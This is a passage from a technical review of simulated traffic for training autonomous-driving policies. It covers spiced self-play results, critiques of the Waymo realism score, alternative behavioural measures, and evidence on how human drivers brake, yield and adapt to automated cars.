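| Simulated steps | About 140 million | 1 billion | 20 billion |

### Spiced self-play

Cornelisse and colleagues returned to small cloned anchors but trained for much longer and varied the amount of human data. They call the method spiced self-play because a small amount of human data, like a spice, changes the result. They cloned one anchor from 30 minutes of data, made up of 200 nine-second recordings of the expert human driver in Waymo's own car. The policy then trained on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, with $\lambda = 0.075$. The whole process took 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

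They tested the policies in 10,000 held-out scenes, with one car under the policy's control and replayed recordings for everyone else.

| Policy | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
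| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made no clear difference to them. But the policy left the road more often, so the combined rate of the two failures fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent.

Most of the skill came from self-play. When the 30-minute anchor drove the car alone, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenes. Self-play guided by the same anchor did so in 97 per cent.

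The comparison with SMART is less clear than the table suggests. The spiced policy receives the recorded human driver's final position, which is not one of SMART's usual inputs. A SMART-controlled car may take a different route from the recorded one, into traffic that cannot react to it. The 30-minute figure covers only the actions that the anchor imitated. The maps, starting positions and destinations for self-play came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours. Cornelisse and colleagues treat these as a separate and cheaper kind of data, but they were essential, since the spiced policy's at-fault rate was 14 per cent with only 10 scenes for self-play.

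Severe collisions also became rarer. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in the car's velocity at impact, which is a good predictor of injury. The share of at-fault collisions in which this change exceeded 15 mph fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent, and the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. The average fell from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s, but the published shares imply that the first average should be at least 2.5 m/s. The averages and the shares may come from different sets of collisions. The 2.0 per cent is also imprecise, since it corresponds to about one collision out of 62.

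The change in pace is easier to interpret. Plain self-play cars finished their drives in 3.8 seconds on average and spiced ones in 6.4 seconds. The discount encourages finishing quickly because, with a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds but only 0.53 after 6.4. The anchor counteracts this. The average error along the route, relative to the recorded human, fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In videos, spiced cars also kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

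The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and then stopped improving. SMART scored 0.755 despite its higher collision rate.

Many Waymo scenes involve little interaction, so Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies on the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed others most often. The at-fault rate was 2.1 to 2.8 per cent for spiced policies with at least 30 minutes of human data and the most self-play scenes, compared with 4.9 per cent for plain self-play and 2.7 per cent for SMART. The advantage over SMART had almost disappeared, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that the margins stayed the same. The reported errors of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points are about what 2,000 independent scenes would give, but the test used 200 scenes run ten times each, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

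### The same policy as driver and as traffic

A trained self-play policy can control the autonomous car or the traffic around a car controlled by another policy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky designed HR-PPO to produce driving partners, while Sisask and colleagues want to put their policy in a real car.

Self-play policies are attractive as traffic because their networks are small. The SPACeR policy has about 65,000 parameters, compared with about 3.2 million for its anchor, and simulates roughly ten times as many scenes per second. This brings reactive, fairly human-like traffic closer to the speed that reinforcement learning needs.

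Chang and colleagues tested 38 driving planners in SPACeR traffic. The planners' scores there agreed less with their scores in replayed traffic than their scores did when a CAT-K model controlled the other cars. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that SPACeR drivers are more reactive, but the evidence is weak because traffic that reacted unrealistically could also change the scores.

A simulated driver can drive well without being a realistic model of human drivers. Some of the simulated drivers around the autonomous car should reproduce human inattention, although the car itself should not. Self-play rewards all of them for avoiding collisions, and if the human data used as an anchor comes from one expert driver, it contains few mistakes to preserve. A policy trained among such drivers may get too little practice with careless ones.

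### Rewards and variety, or human data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues hold that a simple reward, varied drivers and enough experience can produce human-compatible driving. *TerraZero* objects that anchors tie behaviour to recorded demonstrations and restrict what self-play can discover. Spiced self-play partly counters this objection, since its policies drove far better than their anchors. But they left the road more often than policies trained by plain self-play, which may be a result of following an imperfect anchor.

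Cornelisse and colleagues argue that it is hard to know which rewards will produce human conventions. They count nine separately tuned reward terms in GIGAFLOW and prefer to collect a little human data. The junction results from Tartu support this argument, because a policy trained with many reward terms and varied opponents still had no consistent rule about priority.

In the 200 difficult scenes, anchoring the policy to half an hour of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent among replayed humans. Among IDM drivers, they fell only from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, and the share of fully successful drives did not change. If the anchor mainly made the policy more skilful, it should have helped about equally in both kinds of traffic. The larger gain among replayed humans suggests that it made the policy more compatible with human habits, although replayed drivers do not react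 and so show only part of those habits.

Variety in the self-play scenes still matters. Increasing their number from 10 to 50,000 reduced plain self-play's at-fault rate in the same difficult scenes from 46.2 to 4.9 per cent, a much larger change than any anchor produced.

None of these experiments directly compares the two positions. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their plain self-play policy on their very simple reward alone, so their results show that human data helps when the reward specifies very little, but not how much it would add to GIGAFLOW's reward and varied drivers. For rules an engineer can write down, such as stopping at a red light, a carefully specified reward is probably more reliable than half an hour of recordings. Human data seems more useful for judgements such as who goes first or how small a gap is acceptable, if the recordings contain enough examples.

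The two approaches are compatible. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest adding random disturbances, simulated drivers that fail to see other cars, and opponents controlled by the anchor. They acknowledge that replayed and IDM traffic are only stand-ins for people, and that performance on real roads remains an open question.

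## Measuring how human simulated driving is

Researchers usually judge learned proxy drivers by the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), which compares simulated driving with a recording of what people did from the same starting point. Two people may drive differently in the same situation, so a simulated driver can depart from the recording and still be realistic. The score therefore measures how likely the simulator was to produce the recorded driving, rather than how far apart the simulated and recorded cars end up.

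### How the realism score is calculated

The simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. At ten steps a second, this gives 2,560 simulated moments for each road user. The scoring program calculates ten features from these moments.

| Group | Features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.20 |
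| Interaction | Collision, distance to the nearest object, time to collision | 0.45 |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road edge, running a red light | 0.35 |

Collisions and leaving the road each have a weight of 0.25, according to *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* (Cornelisse). The group weights in the table reproduce the totals that *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists for the 2025 leaderboard.

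For each road user and feature, the program sorts the simulated values into bins and treats the share in each bin as a probability. It then looks up the probability of the bin that each recorded value falls into. Ahmadi and colleagues write the score for one scene as

$$\sum_d w_d \left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat P_{d,a}\big(k^*_{d,a,t}\big)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of feature $d$, and $k^*_{d,a,t}$ is the bin of the recorded value for road user $a$ at time $t$. $V$ contains every road user and time step with a usable recording, so the bracket is a geometric mean of probabilities. The final score is the average over all scenes.

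Here is the calculation for the speed of a single car, with invented counts and only five bins.

| Speed | Simulated values | Probability | Recorded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 m/s | 256 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4 m/s | 512 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 4–6 m/s | 1,024 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 6–8 m/s | 640 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 8–10 m/s | 128 | 0.05 | 0 |

$$\left(0.20^{20} \times 0.40^{40} \times 0.25^{20}\right)^{1/80} \approx 0.30$$

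If all 32 futures were exact copies of the recording, the three occupied bins would have probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the result would be 0.35, the highest possible for this car. The maximum is below 1 because the program pools all the moments and ignores their order. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver would not have to brake at exactly the same moment as the recorded one.

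The score also depends on how varied the 32 futures are. Montali and colleagues got a score of 0.338 when they repeated a forecasting model's most likely future 32 times, and 0.421 when they drew different futures from the same model.

### The 2025 version

For the 2025 version, Waymo added the red-light feature and restricted the time-to-collision feature to vehicles. The current program also smooths its estimates of speed and acceleration, and represents objects as capsules instead of boxes when it checks for collisions. In the original version, collisions and leaving the road each made up about 18 per cent of the total, twice as much as any other feature.

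According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards still accept entries. In Lu and colleagues' table of selected 2025 results, SMART-R1 leads with 0.7855, 0.0003 ahead of the next model, and copies of the recordings score 0.8330. Scoring choices can matter more than such margins. Ahmadi and colleagues gave older entries full marks for the missing red-light feature, and their figure for the diffusion model VBD is 0.0175 higher than in Lu and colleagues' table.

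### Cornelisse's tests of the score

Cornelisse, who co-developed HR-PPO, has a practical reason to examine the score, because SMART outscored her spiced self-play policies despite colliding more often.

The first test used only scenes without recorded collisions or off-road events. Copies of the recordings scored 0.820, and a random policy scored 0.454, more than half as much.

She then added artificial collisions to the copies. One collision in each of the 32 futures lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, a drop equal to the collision feature's full weight of 0.25. A collision at every time step of a single future barely changed the score. The program records only whether a road user collided at some point in each future, so the probability of no collision fell from 32/32 to 31/32. This lowers the score by about 0.008, whether the collision lasts for one time step or eight seconds.

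The recordings themselves contain apparent collisions and off-road events. In 5,000 random training scenes, Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2 per cent of trajectories and off-road events in 16.3 per cent. She attributes these mainly to labelling errors, since the dataset represents normal driving. Her explanation is very likely right for the collisions, but some off-road events could be real, such as a car pulling into a driveway. Lu and colleagues report a similar off-road rate of about 17 per cent for recorded driving.

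Another test used 5,000 training scenes that still contained these events. Cornelisse copied the human paths but set every collision and off-road indicator to zero, to represent a driver who behaves like a human but never collides or leaves the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The ranking is approximate because she calculated nine features on training scenes, while the leaderboard uses ten on test scenes.

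A few mismatches can cause a loss this large. If the recording contains a collision and none of the 32 futures does, the recorded event would have a probability of zero, so the program adds 0.1 to each bin, which raises the probability to 0.003. In a scene with four road users, one such mismatch reduces the geometric mean for collisions to about 0.24, even though the other three match perfectly. An ordinary average would be 0.75.

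The imaginary driver may also be impossible to simulate. If the boxes around two parked cars overlap at the start of a scene, they will still overlap eight seconds later, and the program will count a collision however well everyone drives. Learned models can match such errors just by leaving parked cars where they are. This probably helps explain how they score above 0.72 on data with so many faulty labels.

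Speed histograms also ignore the order of events. If a recorded driver slows down before a crosswalk and speeds up after it, while a simulated driver speeds through the crosswalk and slows down afterwards, their histograms could be identical. The bins also have sharp edges. If one bin ends at 4 m/s, a simulated speed of 3.99 m/s counts as a mismatch with a recorded speed of 4.01 m/s, just as 9 m/s would.

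The total score can also hide large errors in ordinary driving, because motion has a weight of only 0.20. In experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, plain self-play scored 0.22 for motion but 0.68 overall. Publishing the score for each feature would make such errors easier to see.

### Matching human driving, including its mistakes

Montali and colleagues, who organised the challenge, had a different purpose from Cornelisse's. They define realistic traffic as traffic that matches the distribution of real driving. They point out that some real drivers are distracted, so removing every collision from a simulator removes part of that distribution. For this purpose, a simulated driver that never makes a mistake should not get full marks.

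Cornelisse acknowledges that the organisers do not present the score as a test of policies for real cars, but argues that many of the problems also affect simulated traffic. Her objection to the labels applies to both uses, because a badly placed box is not evidence of human behaviour. Her proposal to treat collisions and off-road events as hard constraints suits the autonomous car better than the drivers around it.

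The score doesn't fully serve the organisers' purpose either. Suppose one driver in 100 crashes in a certain situation, and each of 100 scenes contains one driver in that situation. A simulator with the correct crash rate gives the recorded outcome a probability of 0.99 in the 99 scenes without a crash and 0.01 in the scene with one, for an average of 0.980. A simulator that never crashes gives it a probability of 1.00 in the 99 scenes without a crash and almost 0 in the scene with one, for an average of 0.990. The less realistic simulator scores higher because the program averages probabilities over scenes. Averaging their logarithms, as in the objective that Montali and colleagues started from, would favour the correct crash rate.

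The score for copies of the recordings is also a misleading target. In the speed example, suppose half of all drivers would have driven like the recorded one and the other half would have stayed still. A perfect simulator would reproduce both choices, which would halve the probability of every recorded speed and give a result of 0.18 instead of 0.35. A copy scores higher only because it already contains what the recorded driver did. Nobody knows what a perfect simulator would score on the whole test, so the best models may be closer to the achievable limit than their distance from 0.8330 suggests.

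### Accepted gaps and yielding

The realism score measures only indirectly how drivers negotiate. Time to collision applies only when one vehicle follows another, so it does not cover two cars approaching a junction at right angles. Contestants also supply the model that controls the autonomous car, and the program scores that car on its resemblance to the recording. The other simulated drivers therefore seldom encounter a car that behaves strangely. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with driving policies that the contestants do not control.

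Cornelisse recommends measuring gap acceptance, yielding and negotiation directly. To measure gap acceptance, a researcher records every gap a waiting driver could have used and whether the driver took it. The rejected gaps are needed because the average accepted gap depends on which gaps were available. In these invented counts, human and simulated drivers accept the same total number of gaps.

| Length of gap | Gaps offered | Humans accept | Simulated drivers accept |
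|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 50 | 25 | 21 |
| 7 seconds | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| All | 170 | 53 | 53 |

The simulated drivers accept short gaps almost twice as often as people do and reject more long ones. Neither error can be seen in the overall acceptance rate of 31 per cent.

Yielding also needs to be measured separately for main roads, side roads and merges, by recording how often each driver goes first when both would arrive at about the same time. The cars in the Tartu junction test never collided, so a crash count would have missed that they had no consistent rule about priority. For a merging policy, the researcher also needs to know how often the driver behind the gap slows down, and how hard.

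These measurements are difficult to make from eight-second clips, because a clip may show only one of the decisions a driver makes during a long wait. Fixed cameras at a junction can record the whole wait.

### Waves and traffic flow

Small errors in each driver can add up to a large error in a line of traffic. The mildly unstable IDM driver from the stability calculation amplifies a 1 m/s speed swing in a slow wave to 1.006 m/s in the next car. If 20 bins covered speeds up to 30 m/s, each would be 1.5 m/s wide, and a difference of 0.006 m/s would almost never change which bin a speed falls in. An eight-second clip also covers only about a seventh of the wave's 55-second period.

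To measure wave growth, a researcher can follow a long line of cars for several minutes and compare how much each car's speed varies. If the standard deviation is 1.0 m/s for the first car and 1.5 m/s for the 41st, the growth per car is

$$\left(\frac{1.5}{1.0}\right)^{1/40} - 1 \approx 1.0\%$$

The same calculation on real traffic gives the value that simulated drivers should reproduce. Lane changes make the calculation less reliable because they break up the line and can start new waves.

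A flow–density curve shows how many cars pass along a road each hour at different traffic densities. Density is the number of cars per kilometre, and flow is density multiplied by speed. For example, 1,800 cars pass each hour when there are 20 cars per kilometre travelling at 90 km/h, but only 1,080 pass when there are 60 per kilometre travelling at 18 km/h. Plotting these measurements for real and simulated traffic shows whether both reach their maximum flow at the same density.

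This curve is sensitive to following distance. At 20 m/s, 5-metre cars that each keep a gap of 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel produce a flow of about 1,950 cars an hour. If the 1.5 seconds becomes 2 seconds, the flow falls by 21 per cent. The realism score could understate an error in following distance, because its distance feature measures the distance to the nearest object in any direction, which may be a car in the next lane. But, as with calibration, matching this curve does not ensure realistic waves.

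A simulator with a low realism score can still be useful for studying traffic flow. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version, well behind the learned models, but emphasises its scale, low computing requirements and interpretability. An engineer training a smoothing controller needs to know how fast traffic waves grow, which neither the score nor those advantages show.

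### Near misses and crashes

A simulated driver can achieve a crash rate of zero by standing still, as Montali and colleagues point out. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to make simulated drivers adjustable. An early model appeared to respond six times as strongly to their speed control as the final model did, but 76 per cent of the road users it controlled had stalled. Researchers should therefore report average speed or progress alongside any measure of safety.

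NeuralNDE, a traffic simulator that Yan, Zou and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to match the statistics of real traffic. Montali and colleagues note that its evaluation compares distributions of vehicle speed and of the distance between vehicles. The shortest distances matter most for safety because they show how often vehicles nearly touch. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) later added the rates of abnormal events among all moving road users, whereas WOSAC scores only a selected group with sufficiently long recordings.

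At junctions, researchers can measure near misses by the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths cross and the other reaching it. A gap of half a second is a near miss even if neither driver brakes. Rahmani and colleagues describe a collision rate that counts only crashes between simulated road users, so that mistakes by the autonomous car do not distort the result.

Crashes are so rare that short clips can't measure their frequency. Suppose human drivers crash once every 500,000 km and a car travels 80 metres in eight seconds. WOSAC uses 44,520 test scenes, so counting one car per scene gives about 3,560 km of recorded driving and 114,000 km across the 32 simulated futures of each scene. Over that simulated distance, a perfectly realistic simulator would produce 0.23 crashes on average. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent takes about 100 crashes, which means 50 million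 km of driving, or 625 million clips with one car each.

Using more clips would not fully solve the problem. Every clip starts in a situation that real drivers had reached, usually safely. If simulated drivers gradually get into danger over several minutes, the clip ends before they crash. Long simulations avoid this and can be inexpensive. At the price Apple quoted for GIGAFLOW, 50 million km would cost less than $250. SMART runs at about 50 times real time, so it would take around three years to simulate that distance if only one car's distance counted and scenes ran one after another.

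The human crash rate is harder to obtain, because Waymo's recordings contain few real crashes and many false collision labels. In this example, a collision label in 4.2 per cent of trajectories amounts to one every 1.9 km, about 260,000 times the assumed human rate. The same errors make simulated collision rates, such as RLFTSim's, hard to interpret. Crash reports would be a better reference if the simulation covers similar roads and counts the same kinds of crash.

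Near misses provide more data than crashes. If they were 1,000 times as common, 100 of them would occur in only 50,000 km of driving. But simulated and real drivers might have the same number of near misses and very different numbers of crashes. This could happen if simulated drivers followed too closely but always braked in time, while real drivers kept larger gaps but sometimes failed to look.

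| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Realism score | Unusual speeds, distances or positions on the road | When events happen, and responses to a car that behaves unlike a human |
| Acceptance rate for each length of gap | Drivers who pull out too readily or wait too long | How the driver behind the gap responds |
| Yielding rate | Wrong conventions about who goes first | Late or abrupt braking by the driver who yields |
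| Growth of speed variation along a line of cars | Waves that grow too quickly or too slowly | Whether slow reactions, poor judgement of distance or lane changes cause them |
| Flow–density curve | Following distances that give the road the wrong capacity | Wave growth and differences between individual drivers |
| Near-miss frequency | Too many or too few close encounters | How often a close encounter ends in a crash |
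| Crash frequency | Serious mistakes that are too common or too rare | Unrealistic driving that does not cause crashes, including standing still |

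## Which human behaviours the policy depends on

A proxy driver has to respond as people would to anything the trained policy might do, including actions that no recorded driver took. As the earlier merging example showed, a model can predict recorded traffic well and still be wrong about how drivers would respond if the car acted differently.

The same problem affects braking. People usually brake hard for something that the driver behind can also see, such as a queue. Suppose a set of recordings contains 100 hard stops. In 90 of them, the driver behind can see the reason and starts braking half a second after the car in front. In the other ten, the brake lights are the only warning and the delay is 1.5 seconds, so the average delay is 0.6 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and brake equally hard to a standstill, each second of delay uses up 20 metres of the gap. A driver 20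 metres behind stops in time with the average delay but crashes with the longer one, which requires a gap of 30 metres. When a policy brakes on a clear road because of a sensor error, the driver behind will always have the longer delay. A model that takes the queue into account could learn both delays, but it would have only ten examples of the longer one.

Statisticians write the two quantities as

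$$P(u \mid a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(u \mid \text{do}(a))$$

Recordings of traffic can be used to estimate the probability that a driver responds with $u$ when another car is observed taking action $a$. Reinforcement learning needs the probability of that response when the car takes action $a$ for any reason, because the policy tries actions for reasons that human drivers don't have. Rahmani and colleagues call this requirement "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the needs of traffic simulation that earlier surveys did not address.

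Some errors in how simulated drivers respond do no harm. Suppose merging is worth 1 if the driver behind makes room and −1 if the cars collide, while waiting is worth 0.8. Merging is then better only if drivers make room more than 90 per cent of the time. If real drivers make room 98 per cent of the time and simulated drivers 93 per cent, the policy correctly learns to merge. If real drivers make room 87 per cent of the time and simulated drivers 92 per cent, the error is still five percentage points, but the policy learns to merge when it should wait.

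### When the model does not control every car

Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, tested whether learned traffic stays realistic around a car that the model does not control. They simulated each Waymo scene in two ways. In one, the model controlled every road user, and in the other, the autonomous car replayed its recorded path while the model controlled the rest. The car really took that path, so replaying it should not make the surrounding traffic less realistic.

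In one scene, the model TrafficBots V1.5 predicted that the autonomous car would drive through a junction. The recorded car stopped when the light turned yellow, and the simulated driver behind ran into it. Schofield and colleagues point out that a policy penalised for collisions would have an incentive not to stop at junctions in such traffic.

This comparison covered 4,393 scenes. Traffic counted as confused if the realism score fell by more than 0.05 when the autonomous car replayed its path, whether or not the score included that car.

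| Model | Realism score | Scenes with confused traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP has a higher realism score than TrafficBots, but its traffic was confused in more than twice as many scenes. Schofield and colleagues attribute the confusion to training. TrafficBots and GUMP are trained on their own simulated drives, where they control every road user and can produce a future that suits every car, whereas SMART is trained on recorded steps. Control dropout makes the training of TrafficBots and GUMP more like SMART's by having randomly chosen road users follow their recordings, with a probability of 10 per cent.

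The usual realism score also leaves out some of the road users who directly influence the autonomous car. The replay changed TrafficBots' score by an average of 0.042 for those influential road users, compared with 0.025 for the usual set. When the researchers scored both groups together, the share of scenes with confused traffic rose from 16.7 to 24.8 per cent.

This is a fairly mild test, because the replayed car only repeats what it did on the real road. SMART's 0.6 per cent means that its traffic can handle ordinary driving by a car it does not control, but a merge that no human would attempt could still produce an unrealistic response. SMART might also become more sensitive after CAT-K fine-tuning, in which the model drives every car. The tables cover tests of simulators, not of policies trained in them, so the effect on a policy's behaviour at yellow lights remains a prediction.

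Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, trained driving planners and compared reactive with non-reactive training data. They moved the autonomous car off its recorded path, generated matching camera images and added these scenes to real training data. In the reactive version, the other vehicles followed the IDM. They tested the planner, which learned to score possible paths, on a benchmark of 244 difficult real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones that continue from them.

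With real data alone, a smaller and a larger version of Tian and colleagues' planner scored 38.3 and 41.9 out of 100. Adding 141,000 non-reactive scenes raised the scores to 43.7 and 45.6, while adding 120,000 reactive scenes raised them to 44.4 and 46.7. Most of the improvement came from having simulated data at all, and reactivity added only about one point. Part of that point may reflect similarity between training and testing, since the benchmark's traffic is also reactive. The planner learned from stored scenes, so the result is little evidence about reinforcement learning in a closed loop, where a policy can discover over many attempts how to make other drivers give way.

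### Braking and following behind the car

A traffic-smoothing controller depends heavily on the drivers behind it, who determine how quickly traffic waves return, as they did on Interstate 24. A policy that drives through ordinary traffic must account for how closely the driver behind is likely to follow and how that driver will respond if the autonomous vehicle brakes.

*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's public recordings with traffic filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix. The Waymo data contained too few short headways (the time between one vehicle and the next) and too little abrupt braking. One likely reason is that Waymo's software smooths each vehicle's path using both earlier and later sensor data. But the Phoenix recordings are from January 2023, while the Waymo ones were made in several cities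 before 2021, so differences in location and in the automated cars' own software could explain some of the discrepancy.

A proxy driver fitted to driving data may keep a comfortable distance and never have to brake hard. The policy can then learn that its own sudden braking has no consequences for the vehicle behind. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that short gaps were common among 63 people in a driving simulator. When a fifth of the surrounding vehicles were automated trucks, participants spent 28.5 per cent of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and 13.9 per cent less than 1 second behind.

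Simulated drivers can also brake too weakly. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers fitted four car-following models to each driver and then staged an emergency. All four models underestimated how hard people braked. A simulated driver based on such a model would hit the policy's car when a person would have stopped, and the policy would learn to avoid braking even when it should brake.

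### Yielding and accepting gaps

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured how human drivers cut in on each other in Waymo's recordings. In 3,172 cases, the median gap between the entering car and the one behind was 9.57 metres. The car behind then slowed by a median of 1.42 km/h over two seconds. It had little need to brake because the entering car was typically 3.8 km/h faster, so the gap widened by itself.

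The IDM handles a typical cut-in of this kind quite well. With the parameters from the earlier worked example, a driver travelling at 34 km/h first brakes at 0.6 m/s² and loses about 1 km/h before speeding up again. If the entering car is 10 km/h slower, the same driver makes an emergency stop, braking at 6.8 m/s². The recordings contain little evidence on whether a person would do the same, because drivers seldom cut in that slowly. In 91 per cent of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo car, the entering vehicle was at least as fast as the Waymo. A policy trained among IDM drivers could still learn to enter slowly and rely on them to make an emergency stop.

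*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) examined cooperation in 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset. It used a clustering algorithm to classify the vehicles changing lane, and the vehicles behind them in the new lane, as cooperative or uncooperative. Automated cars were more often cooperative in both roles. For about 11 per cent of the vehicles behind, and 4 per cent of those changing lane, the estimated payoffs formed a social dilemma, in which cooperation is safer overall but leaves a driver open to exploitation.

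These figures probably overstate how willing drivers are to make room, because a driver who closes the gap may prevent the lane change, so the refusal goes unrecorded. Chung and colleagues also present their work mainly as a method, because the data contain inaccuracies. A merging policy trained without examples of drivers refusing to make room learns to push in. At junctions, the corresponding fault is learning a wrong convention about priority, as in the self-play example.

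### Differences between drivers and places

In Chen and colleagues' simulator study, stable differences between people accounted for 52 to 61 per cent of the variation in the main driving measures. The lane layout, the share of trucks and the order of the drives together explained no more than 10 per cent. Most participants were under 30 and recruited through a university, so the general population probably varies more. Chen and colleagues also cite a road experiment in which the same driver behaved quite differently from one run to the next.

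If every simulated driver responds in the same way, a policy gains nothing by watching how a particular driver behaves. If only half of real drivers make room for a merging car, as in the earlier example, merging without checking earns a reward of 1 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of zero. Edging towards the gap first to see whether the driver behind slows down might lose 0.05 through the delay but would avoid the collisions. When simulated drivers always make room, checking only adds delay, so the policy learns not to do it.

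There is less evidence about differences between places. SMART scored lower on an unfamiliar dataset, but partly because of differences in measurement. Alhuraish and colleagues warn that their results from American cities may not apply elsewhere. A policy that learns how large a gap drivers accept in one city may hesitate or force its way in when driving in another.

The type of vehicle ahead also affects how closely people follow. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment spent 13.2 per cent of their time behind trucks at gaps under 1.5 seconds, compared with 28.3 per cent of their time behind cars. Yet the road studies Chen and colleagues cite found that people followed trucks and vans more closely than cars. To reproduce either pattern, a model would need a different time gap for each type of lead vehicle, which the standard IDM does not have.

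### Late reactions, inattention and rule-breaking

Public recordings are poorly suited to measuring these behaviours. Zhang, Chung and colleagues cite work showing that 71.7 per cent of traffic-light states in Waymo's raw data are unknown or missing, so researchers cannot simply count how often people run red lights. Smoothing the data can hide the moment when a driver notices a hazard, and the recordings do not show where human drivers were looking.

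Driving simulators can record a person's gaze and stage emergencies safely, but they are a poor guide to how often people crash. Chen and colleagues recorded 113 close rear-end conflicts, even after excluding the areas just before merges, and the simulator registered contact between the vehicles in 44 per cent of them. That is about 50 contacts in roughly 3,000 km, far more than in real driving. Chen and colleagues also cite a comparison in which people responded more slowly, braked less and were less sensitive to closing speed in a simulator than in real traffic.

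Reaction delay can matter for traffic smoothing even when there is no crash. *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) compares simulated drivers with and without delays and individual differences. One automated car could stabilise fewer human-driven cars when both were included. A controller trained among identical drivers who react instantly may therefore perform worse in real traffic than in simulation.

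A policy for ordinary traffic can learn to rely on other drivers being more attentive than real people always are. It may brake late because the simulated driver behind it always reacts at once, or enter a junction on green without checking for a driver running the red light. If engineers script simulated drivers to make mistakes too often, the policy may instead stop at green lights or refuse to merge.

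### Adaptation to automated cars

People may respond differently to an autonomous car than to one driven by a person, but proxy drivers fitted to human traffic treat the two the same. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) describes an experiment with a line of cars in which the second could switch between automated and human driving, and instruments recorded the human driver of the third. People followed the automated car differently and found following it more comfortable. According to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), an experiment with an automated Chevrolet Bolt also found shorter headways.

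Other field tests suggest that drivers' response to an automated car depends on what they believe about it. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* cites one in which drivers' trust in the technology mattered more than how the automated car drove. Chung and colleagues cite another test, in which drivers responded differently only when they could see that the car was automated.

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 people in the Netherlands with a car that only appeared to be automated. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and kept a shorter headway after overtaking it. However, Chung and colleagues note that car-following did not differ significantly in the same test.

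Large sets of recordings generally show shorter headways behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones, but the two groups also differ in other ways. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used data from Lyft's automated cars to examine three explanations that require no change in how people drive: the traffic conditions differed between the two groups, the automated cars drove more steadily, and their driving differed from that of human leaders in other ways. All three contributed to the shorter headways. A good car-following model would already respond to a steadier leader, so a simulation would need a special rule for automated cars only to account for the remaining difference.

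Cut-ins are more directly relevant to a policy that leaves wide gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues compared 3,172 cut-ins in front of human drivers with 706 in front of Waymo cars.

| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
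| Median speed advantage of the entering car | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference in gaps is statistically clear but small, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of −0.22. If one cut-in of each kind were picked at random, the gap in front of the Waymo car would be shorter about 57 per cent of the time. The shortest gaps, however, were less common in front of Waymo cars.

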